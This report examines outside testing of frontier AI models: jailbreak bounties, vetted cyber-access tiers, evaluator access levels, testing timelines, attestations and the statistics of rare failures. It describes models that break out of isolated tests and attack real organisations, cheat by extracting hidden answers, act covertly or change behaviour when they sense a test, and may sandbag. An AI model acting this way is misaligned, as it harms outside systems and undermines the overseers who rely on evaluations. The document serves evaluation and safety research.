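Anthropic has published more about its earlier contests than participants in its permanent programme are allowed to disclose. In the first contest, it invited people to attack a prototype of Constitutional Classifiers, its safety filters against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to answer ten forbidden questions in detail. Anthropic counted 183 active participants and estimated that they spent more than 3,000 hours on the task over two months. That averages about 16 hours each, a serious effort for a volunteer but much less than a determined group could put in.

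Anthropic then ran a public challenge in February 2025, with eight levels and a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams passed every level and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, another used a borderline-universal one, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks.

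All four teams got the answers that the filters were meant to block, and Anthropic paid all four. Under the rules of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contest, the two teams that used separate jailbreaks would not have qualified for a fixed prize. A report that counted only universal jailbreaks would have shown one clear success, or two with the borderline case, instead of four.

The contest ran only from 3 to 10 February, so its results describe one version of the filters in one week. Anthropic could then use the findings to strengthen the filters. It has also let testers attack filters before release. One programme, for its next generation of safeguards, offered up to $15,000, and a later round, which tested new filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, offered up to $25,000. A failure found at this stage can be fixed before it affects customers, but the public may never learn about it.

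### Vetted access for security work

Bounty participants attack a model's safeguards, whereas members of a vetted-access tier mostly use the model to attack or defend other systems. Vendors created these tiers partly because filters were hindering legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

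OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and has since divided it into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. It offers several of OpenAI's general models with looser safeguards, or "reduced refusals" in OpenAI's terms, but no specialist models. SiliconANGLE notes that Blue doesn't support checking whether attackers could exploit a newly found flaw. Red supports this work and includes GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model built for security work. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval.

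Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Existing members had to meet the new security requirements by 1 October 2026 or lose access. With a few exceptions, Red is open only to approved businesses and other organisations. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, which favours established firms over students with good ideas. In April, an OpenAI researcher, Fouad Matin, told reporters that "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". But the first users of the new model were to be vetted vendors, organisations and researchers, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

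Members of either tier may use the models only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Membership does not permit them to attack the vendor's own safeguards, and neither does Anthropic's exception for security research.

Members can still learn a lot about what the models can do. A task failure by GPT-5.6 Cyber is better evidence of a missing skill than a refusal by the standard version, but it isn't conclusive, because some safeguards remain on even in Red. The specialist models are not helpful-only models either. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to be more cautious about users' intentions.

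Approved members can also test a model with standard safeguards without noticing. Daybreak is off by default in the Codex app, and requests made with it off get standard safeguards. Blue loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6 Astra or the later GPT-6.1 Sol. Through the API, recent models apply standard safeguards unless the request names a Daybreak tier. A tester who overlooks this may report that a loosened model refused when she was testing one with standard safeguards. She should record the model, tier and setting for every request.

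Access can also end for reasons unrelated to the tester's conduct. In August 2026, some researchers outside the United States and Europe reportedly lost access to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, and OpenAI called the loss a technical error. If a lockout interrupts a test, the tester should report how many planned attempts she completed, because an unfinished test can look like a null result.

Governments have also restricted access. In June 2026, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after their release to comply with a directive from President Trump that barred foreign nationals from using them. Mythos 5 was already limited to approved users, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Later that month, OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at Trump's request. While such limits last, foreign testers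 may be unable to check what American testers report.

### What an invitation can and cannot replace

The best argument for invited testing is that it gives testers access no customer has. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of biology experts a helpful-only model and let them try complete scenarios of their own. The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

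Outsiders can also improve a vendor's own tests. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst case. Few outside groups had the resources to repeat this work, so OpenAI asked outside groups to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the final procedure in response, and published the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting others.

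Bounties also fill a gap in the vendor's own reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives jailbreak scores for the model without the safeguards used in the finished product, so the scores cover only one layer of protection. If the filters are on, a bounty tests the layers together, using people who can think of attacks that an automated test might miss.

Longpre and colleagues, who proposed the safe harbour for independent testers, argue that company access programmes are an inadequate substitute for independent research. They object that the programmes represent too little of the research community, lack funding and depend on corporate incentives. The funding objection is weaker for a bounty with a $50,000 prize and free access to the model, although someone who finds nothing may work for weeks without pay. The other two objections are stronger, because OpenAI and Anthropic choose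 the participants in their biology bounties, write the questions and judge the answers.

Invited testing works best on dangers the vendor already takes seriously, and is much less likely to reveal a problem the vendor hasn't thought of or would rather not publicise. For example, a school nurse who finds that a chatbot gives teenagers bad advice about dieting has no obvious prize to claim. OpenAI might consider her report case by case under its public bounty if she could show a direct path to harm and a specific fix, but much of her evidence would be a pattern across many conversations.

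A tester who wants both access and the freedom to publish should consider studying the public product and publishing her results before she joins a bounty, so that she can keep the two sets of findings separate. If she joins first, she may later struggle to prove that an idea came from outside the programme. Dated notes from before she signed would help, as would a written answer from the vendor about which of her earlier findings the agreement covers.

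## Agreeing the scope of a contracted evaluation: depth, information and time

A contracted evaluator, unlike a bounty participant, can negotiate her terms. Much of her report's value depends on what she agrees before testing starts.

An evaluator should first settle which claim the test is meant to support. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates claims about what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and whether it outperforms another model. A test of ability needs the safeguards off and the best tools the evaluator can build, while a test of the safeguards needs them set exactly as they will be for customers. If the evaluator agrees only to "test the model for cyber risk", she may discover in the final week of testing that she has the wrong version.

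The two sides also have to agree on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry. OpenAI asks evaluators who measure its models' abilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own harness. But an evaluator restricted to the vendor's harness can underestimate a model. In November 2025 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on software tasks. In METR's harness, the model had an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 40 minutes. In the Codex harness, METR put the figure at under an hour.

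### Three dimensions of access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into three dimensions: how much of the model the evaluator can access, what the vendor tells her about it, and how much time she has. They combine these into three access levels.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, with a helpful-only version, full reasoning and a switch for the filters | Adds fine-tuning, control of sampling, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds all of the model's internals and direct access to the filters |
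| Information | Instructions given to the model, topics in its training data, statements about the vendor's own tests | Adds the vendor's settings and detailed test methods | Adds full internal test reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

At AL1, an evaluator can find skills that refusals, filters or deliberate underperformance would hide from a customer, and can do so while the vendor can still withhold the model. The vendor's main added risk is that a dishonest evaluator, or someone who has stolen an evaluator's password, could misuse the helpful-only model.

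At AL2, a tester can fine-tune the model to bring out skills that safety training has suppressed but not removed. She can also find rare behaviour more easily. If a model has a 2% chance of starting its answer to a dangerous question with "Sure" instead of "Sorry", a tester who reads 20 answers has about a two-in-three chance of never seeing it (0.98 to the twentieth power). A tester who can read the model's word probabilities sees the 2% at once. But a competitor can use those probabilities to work out details of the model's size and design, and leaked notes on the filters' weak points would help attackers.

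AL3 is for failures that may never show up in ordinary answers, such as backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding these. Full internal reports also let the evaluator check whether the vendor's own tests support its public statements. AL3 is also the riskiest level for the vendor, because someone with enough access to the internals might reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights, and competitors could copy its training methods.

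Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach". Vendors have already offered fine-tuning and word probabilities in some form, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government testers details such as filter scores and known vulnerabilities. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They relied on public information, so private arrangements may go further.

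Vendors' security concerns go beyond the depth of access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in the Google-supported *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Their seven categories of risk include model theft and manipulation, but also accidental exposure, stolen credentials and persistent access. A forgotten account is dangerous even if it allows only black-box queries, and an expiry date reduces that danger better than a ban on fine-tuning would. For deeper access, Charnock and colleagues suggest on-site work, or an interface that lets evaluators run some white-box tools while the weights stay on the vendor's servers. They acknowledge that such controls take up staff time.

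### Does deeper access find more failures?

The clearest published numbers concern evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test and adjust its behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that OpenAI and Apollo, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, ran on OpenAI's o3. The researchers edited the model's reasoning as it worked. When they removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester with ordinary black-box access can't edit the reasoning, so she would have measured one rate without learning that it depended on whether o3 considered that it might be in a test.

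Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview with probes, which search a model's internal activity for patterns linked to a particular idea. The probes and a related tool found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, while the model voiced this awareness at a rate of 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness in this model and in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

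Even access to the reasoning alone can change how an evaluator interprets a result. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 in a setting where the model understood that high scores might lead to some of its abilities being removed or its release being blocked. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 still answered correctly. That result is less reassuring because Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the reasoning that the model knew its alignment was being tested in 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples.

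Based on results like these, Apollo Research argues that evaluators should assume models are always aware of the test and that this affects every black-box result. It asks for the model's full reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards and access to the model's internal activity. It also proposes parity, where outside evaluators get the same kinds of access as the vendor's own testers unless the vendor can show that the evaluators don't need it. Parity is probably the most useful of these demands in a negotiation, because the vendor has already shown that the access is workable.

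None of these experiments compared how many failures two outside teams found when testing the same hosted model with different depths of access. A vendor ran or took part in each experiment, and the o3 experiment covers only one older model. A probe can also misidentify what it detects. The numbers measure how models tend to behave, so they don't show that white-box access would reveal more hacking skill, for example. For hidden skills, Charnock and colleagues cite studies of downloadable models in which attacks on the internals uncovered failures that questioning had missed, but hosted models may be trained differently. Apollo is also an evaluator, so it would benefit from the access it recommends. The evidence is good enough to justify distrusting a black-box test that finds no deception, but too thin to estimate how many failures such tests miss.

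### How much time evaluators get

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which vendors can sign, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks and test methods. Most publicly documented tests have been shorter, as the examples below show. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from Charnock and colleagues. The other examples come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen researched with Claude Opus 4.6 and then spot-checked.

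| Model and release | Evaluator | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
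| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These cases may not be typical, because many vendors don't disclose how long outsiders had to test. The GPT-5 evaluation came closest to the European norm. METR received its first version of the model 20 working days before the release, but it shared preliminary results on the seventeenth of those days.

Vendors have practical reasons for short windows. A long test can delay a release and needs staff to oversee it. The model may also change so much in four weeks that the evaluator's results apply to a version nobody will use. Starting earlier is one way around this. The AI Security Institute probed prototypes of OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between rounds. An evaluator could likewise build her tests on an early version and use the last week to repeat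 the most important ones on the final model.

Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones, build a suitable harness or rerun failed tests. They fall back on existing tools and public benchmarks, which tend to find only obvious problems. METR had two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and didn't manage a fully like-for-like comparison of its harness with Codex. Apollo received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time, so it gave no formal assessment.

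A rushed evaluator may also skip reading transcripts carefully, which can make the score badly wrong. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 11 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours, which an evaluator with no time to look for cheating might have published. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, and METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

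### METR's GPT-5 assessment: what it could check and what it took on trust

METR's assessment of GPT-5 shows why an evaluator needs information as well as access. METR wanted to know whether GPT-5 or its near successors could cause a catastrophic loss of control, for instance by speeding up AI research more than tenfold, or by acquiring their own computing resources and evading shutdown. GPT-5 had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 17 minutes. METR judged this score far too low for either danger, provided it reflected the model's real ability.

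METR's evaluation of GPT-5 could have been misleading if the model had underperformed on purpose, if its training had taught it to hide its intentions, or if OpenAI had better tools that METR knew nothing about.

METR could examine the first possibility itself, because OpenAI gave it the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of that reasoning helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The review also caught many cases of cheating.

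METR asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" on matters METR couldn't examine. The answers were attestations, which are formal statements by a vendor that the evaluator can't check directly. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI also attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. Readers of the public report can't see the exact wording. Sato, who works at METR, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the redactions covered specific language from the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report, and that they did not affect METR's conclusions.

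METR used the same approach for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later and this time published a summary of the assurances. The first two columns below condense that summary, and the third suggests what an evaluator would need to check each statement herself.

| What METR had to assume | What OpenAI asserted | What a direct check would need |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no reason to hide information | It had not suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to disguise misaligned reasoning | Training records and the rules for rewarding the model |
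| The model was not suddenly much better at underperforming or tampering | Its abilities matched the trend in computing power used for training | Computing figures and earlier versions of the model |
| OpenAI's own evidence agreed with METR's | It knew of nothing that directly contradicted the core results, and had shared any tools known to improve performance drastically | Full internal test reports |
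| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage safety work | It did not rely on the model for critical safety functions | Access logs and interviews with staff |

METR said that it had not verified these assertions and assumed they were true. The assertions are still useful because someone at the vendor has to look into the question before answering it, and a false answer leaves a written record.

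However, an honest vendor can also be wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that misconfigurations caused some of the company's training runs to use a model's reasoning as training material. Anthropic works hard to avoid this because it may teach a model to conceal its thinking. Before it found the misconfigurations, Anthropic could have attested in good faith that no such training had taken place. An evaluator should therefore ask how and when the vendor checked each statement, and get a promise that it will correct any that turn out to be false.

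METR received more for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, including a "railfree" version of the model and reports of incidents inside OpenAI. It still could not rule out that future training would merely make models better at evading OpenAI's monitoring. METR considers this impossible to check in a traditional pre-release test, because checking it requires deep access to internal systems. One response is to use embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the company.

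Readers of an evaluation also need to know how much of it rests on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of companies. At AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and an examination of the whole organisation. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. These levels measure something different from AL1 to AL3, since an evaluator with white-box access could know a model very well and still not know how the company decides whether to release it.

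### Protecting the test questions

The evaluator also has reason to keep her test questions confidential. If they end up in training data, a later model may do well on them because it remembers the answers. OpenAI calls this contamination and advises evaluators to use private or newly written tasks. Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is in a test of hacking skill. It could also hide a failure in a test of good behaviour, because the model has learned how to respond to exactly those questions. A vendor could also adjust its filters to block the questions it has seen while similar ones still get through.

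An evaluator testing a hosted model has to send her questions to the vendor's machines, so she needs a contract to protect them. The strongest term is that the vendor logs nothing, as OpenAI has agreed for some tests. A weaker term lets the vendor keep the exchanges for a fixed time but forbids it to train on them or show them to the people who build its models and filters. The evaluator can also hold back some questions for later use. If a future model does much better on the old questions than on comparable fresh ones, a likely reason is that the old questions were in its training data.

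Under no-logging terms, the vendor loses a way to investigate misuse of the evaluator's account, and the evaluator can't use the vendor's logs to support her findings if the vendor disputes them. She should keep complete transcripts herself, under security measures the vendor has agreed to.

### Tighter rules after July 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models had reached the internet from test environments belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluation company, and gained access to the systems of three real organisations.

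Anthropic's prompts told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real website that happened to share its name with the exercise's fictional company. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. None of the affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed.

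OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had also attacked a real website from a misconfigured Irregular test. The AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, had connected its tests to the internet on purpose so that models could work as a human attacker would. It named the systems that were in scope but didn't tell the models how they could use the open internet. AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

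Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. By 31 August it had resumed them, but only for partners who follow a set of practices:

- They run tests in a hardened environment with no internet access by default, and check the isolation before every evaluation.
- They first have the model try to escape, under close human supervision, and fix what it finds.
- They confirm that each task is solvable, because a model stuck on an impossible one is more likely to look for a way around it.
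- They state in every prompt what is in and out of scope, as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment.
- They monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and stop any run that leaves its scope.

OpenAI announced a review of its terms for outside testing, including internet access, credentials, monitoring and incident reporting, but set no new rules in its post. The AI Security Institute changed its protocols, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

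These restrictions are well justified, since people who had not consented had their systems broken into. But a sealed environment is less realistic and may understate what a model could do with tools from the open internet. Anthropic acknowledges this trade-off and says it will work with evaluators whose tests need an internet connection. Clear instructions also change what a test measures, because a model that stays in scope when told to may still go outside it when a customer forgets to give that instruction. Anthropic admits that its own pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added a deliberately misconfigured task with no permitted solution, and outside evaluators could ask to run a similar task in a fully simulated environment.

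Anthropic's conditions apply to cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, so they are not a good enough reason for a vendor to delay a study of medical advice.

### Terms to settle before the test

If the vendor refuses a term, the evaluator can sometimes ask for another in exchange. Charnock and colleagues suggest that access to word probabilities can make up for some lost days, because the evaluator then needs fewer samples. Extra documents are little use if she has no time to read them, and even the complete training data is a poor substitute for access to the model's internals when she is looking for a backdoor. Her report should list any terms she asked for and did not get. Permission to publish also belongs in the contract.

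| Term | What to write down | What its absence can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the test concerns ability, safeguards or a comparison | A sound result that answers the wrong question |
| Version | The exact model and settings, with a right to retest after changes | Findings about a model that customers never use |
| Depth | Reasoning, fine-tuning and internals, ideally on par with the vendor's own testers | No way to tell a missing skill from a hidden one |
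| Harness and budget | Permitted tools, number of attempts and computing allowance | A low score caused by poor tools |
| Time | Working days from the moment access works, including days for reading transcripts | No new tests, and cheating that nobody notices |
| Attestations | Each statement, how the vendor checked it, and a duty to correct it | Conclusions that rest on an outdated or mistaken assurance |
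| Test questions | Who may keep, read or train on them | Later scores that reflect memory |
| Boundaries | Permitted targets, internet access and who verifies the isolation | Attacks on real systems |
| Incidents | Who can stop a run, and whom to notify and how fast | Harm that continues while the parties work out who should act |
| End of access | When accounts expire and who keeps the transcripts | An open door for attackers, or a dispute without evidence |

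## Rate limits and budgets: how many attempts a test needs

An evaluator can negotiate the number of attempts in her contract, while an ordinary customer gets as many as the vendor's limits and her own budget allow. The number of attempts determines how rare a failure either is likely to find and how much evidence a null result provides.

### What a null result rules out

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one in 10,000 requests of a certain kind, so its failure rate p is 0.0001. A single attempt produces no failure with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, n attempts all produce no failure with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

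With 3,000 attempts, the tester has only a 26% chance of seeing at least one failure. The other 74% of the time, she gets a false negative even though she has made no mistake.

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n independent attempts can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. This bound is the failure rate p at which all n attempts would pass only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

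After 3,000 attempts without a failure, the tester can therefore say that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If the model receives a million similar requests a day, there could still be up to 1,000 failures a day. The true number in this example is 100 a day, but she cannot determine that from her results.

By the same rule, a tester needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs at rate p. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, she needs about 30,000 attempts. At 1,000 attempts a day the test takes 30 days, and after the first week she has only an even chance of having seen a failure.

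| Independent attempts | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure | Highest rate still plausible after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 in 33 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1 in 330 |
| 3,000 | 26% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 in 3,300 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 1 in 10,000 |

These figures assume that the tester recognises every failure. If her grading misses half of them, her chance of finding at least one in 30,000 attempts drops from 95% to 78%. An automated grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would also produce about 30 false alarms in the same test, alongside about three real failures, so someone has to read the flagged answers.

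Vendors can fairly reply that caps limit attackers in the same way. With a cap of 1,000 requests a day, an attacker who relies on a 1-in-10,000 failure has about a 10% chance of success each day. But a cap on each customer doesn't prevent failures that ordinary users trigger by accident, because those depend on total traffic across all customers.

### What current limits and prices allow

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the company's most capable model at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40. If a question and its answer each take 1,000 tokens, one attempt costs 6 cents with Astra and 4.8 cents with Fable 5.2. The 30,000 attempts would cost $1,800 or $1,440.

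Both vendors sort customers into tiers with different limits. The table compares a low tier with the highest standard tier, using OpenAI's figures from September 2026 and Anthropic's from 1 December. The last two rows follow from the prices above.

| | Astra, Tier 1 | Astra, Tier 5 | Fable 5.2, Start | Fable 5.2, Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | 500 | 15,000 | 4,000 | 13,000 |
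| Tokens per minute | 500,000 | 40 million | 500,000 in, 100,000 out | 4 million in, 800,000 out |
| Monthly spending limit | $100 | $200,000 | $500 | $200,000 |
| Attempts per month | 1,700 | 3.3 million | 10,400 | 4.2 million |
| Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure in a month | 15% | Over 99.9% | 65% | Over 99.9% |

For a new customer who sends short questions, the monthly spending limit matters far more than the per-minute limits. A Tier 1 customer could use up the monthly allowance in about seven minutes.

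She can often get a higher spending limit. OpenAI moves customers to higher tiers automatically as they spend, and after $250 in payments the monthly limit rises to $5,000, enough for the whole test. Anthropic also moves customers up over time, based on their usage history and account standing, but new customers may start in an Evaluation tier with limits below the published ones. A customer who reaches the cap on the Start tier has to wait until the first of the next month unless Anthropic grants a higher limit. At $500 a month, the Fable test would run into a third calendar month.

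OpenAI halves the price for batches of requests that don't need an immediate answer, which brings the Astra test down to $900. On GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, 30,000 attempts would cost $18. A tester can use a cheap model to check her questions and grading before she pays for the expensive one, but finding nothing on Luna is poor evidence about Astra.

If Astra produces longer answers, at 10,000 tokens per attempt, the same test costs $15,300. Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits on public products "may prevent statistically significant evaluation results", and the risk is greatest for tests like this one.

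In a test of the model itself, n should include only completed answers from that model, not errors or blocked requests. Both vendors restrict how quickly traffic can grow, so a test that starts at full speed can produce errors even below the normal limits. OpenAI counts unsuccessful requests towards the limit per minute. Limits apply to the organisation, so a colleague's project can use up part of the allowance.

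### Many prompts or many repeats

In practice, failures cluster because some prompts trigger them and most don't, so attempts don't all have the equal chance of failure assumed so far. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 can trigger a harmful answer, and does so 10% of the time. The overall rate is again 1 in 10,000, but the tester's chance of finding a failure now depends on how she divides her attempts among prompts.

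| How she uses 10,000 attempts | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|
| 10,000 different prompts, once each | 63% |
| 1,000 prompts, 10 times each | 48% |
| 100 prompts, 100 times each | 9.5% |

In the last row, 100 repeats would almost certainly expose any faulty prompt in the set, but the set probably contains none. The chance that at least one of 100 prompts is faulty is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%, and further repeats can't raise it.

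A null result from 10,000 attempts is also much weaker if they reuse the same 100 prompts. The rule of three requires independent attempts, and the tester has only 100 independent prompts, so she can say only that fewer than about 3% of prompts are faulty. If each faulty prompt failed 10% of the time, the overall failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 330. Applying the rule to all 10,000 attempts would wrongly put that rate below 1 in 3,300.

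A thousand prompts reworded from ten templates may behave more like ten prompts than a thousand, so testers should report how many distinct situations they tried as well as the total number of attempts.

Testers looking for unknown failures usually do better to try many different prompts first and then repeat the suspicious ones. Repeats are more useful when the tester already knows which request matters. For example, a hospital that plans to send a model the same triage instructions thousands of times a day needs to know how often the model fails on them.

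### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some failures are so rare that no outside tester could afford to find them. If a failure occurs once in 10 million requests, a tester would need 30 million attempts for a 95% chance of finding it, which would cost $1.8 million with Astra. A model that receives a billion requests a day would still fail this way about 100 times a day.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from small samples. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tested Anthropic's models. They start from the fact that a prompt that gives one harmless answer may still have a small chance of giving a harmful one. If prompt i fails with probability p_i, the chance of at least one failure across all the prompts is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)...(1 − p_n). This is the earlier formula with a different rate for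 each prompt. The combined chance can be high even if no single prompt is likely to fail.

The method then works as follows:

1. Estimate the failure probability p of each prompt in a sample of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts above it.
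4. Extend the line to estimate the highest failure probability among, say, 90,000 prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record values, such as the highest flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of a few known distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution.

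The method was tested on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when predicting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was much larger, a factor of about 50, which suggests that some forecasts missed badly. A simpler statistical model had an average error of a factor of about 250. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler model.

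Outsiders would have trouble repeating most of this work, because Jones and colleagues usually calculated the probability of a specific harmful answer from the model's word probabilities, which testers with black-box access don't have. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they instead sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million in total, and searched them for a keyword. The average error was a factor of about 1.5. Even 1,000 prompts with 100 answers each would cost $6,000 with Astra. For the same money, a tester could try 100,000 different prompts once each, which is better for finding an example of a failure, though the forecast is more useful if she needs an estimate for traffic far beyond her budget.

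All these forecasts also assume that future prompts will resemble the tested ones, but attackers adapt and new customers use models in new ways. The largest forecasts covered up to 1,000 times as many prompts as the samples. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend to billions of requests but haven't shown that it does. The models they used are also now well out of date.

Another approach is to train a model to produce examples of the rare behaviour directly. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for doing this by how many model calls they need and how realistic and varied their examples are. No earlier training method beat the simple baseline of collecting real failures by ordinary sampling and fine-tuning the original model on them. An outside tester would first have to find those failures, and OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for Astra.

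### Long agent runs

Each attempt in an agent test can take hours and millions of tokens, so testers can make far fewer attempts. The AI Security Institute (AISI) let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on cybersecurity tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular, which worked with AISI on the study, paid close to $100 per attempt for a few of the hardest challenges. At $10 each, 30,000 attempts would cost $300,000.

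Those runs used models released up to November 2025. A run on Astra that used all 50 million tokens would cost at least $50, even if every token were repeated input at OpenAI's reduced price of $1 per million.

Costs vary widely between tasks. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a public comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks that cost $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or less than $2 per run on average. The cost of running one agent on a whole benchmark varied by a factor of about 10,000, so a tester should run a small pilot before promising a number of attempts.

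The most demanding tests have very small samples. In one of its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview and two other models an average of ten runs each at up to 100 million tokens. Several older models got five. If ten runs show no failure, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, and after five clean runs it could be 45%. (The rule of three is too rough for such small numbers, so these figures come from the exact formula.)

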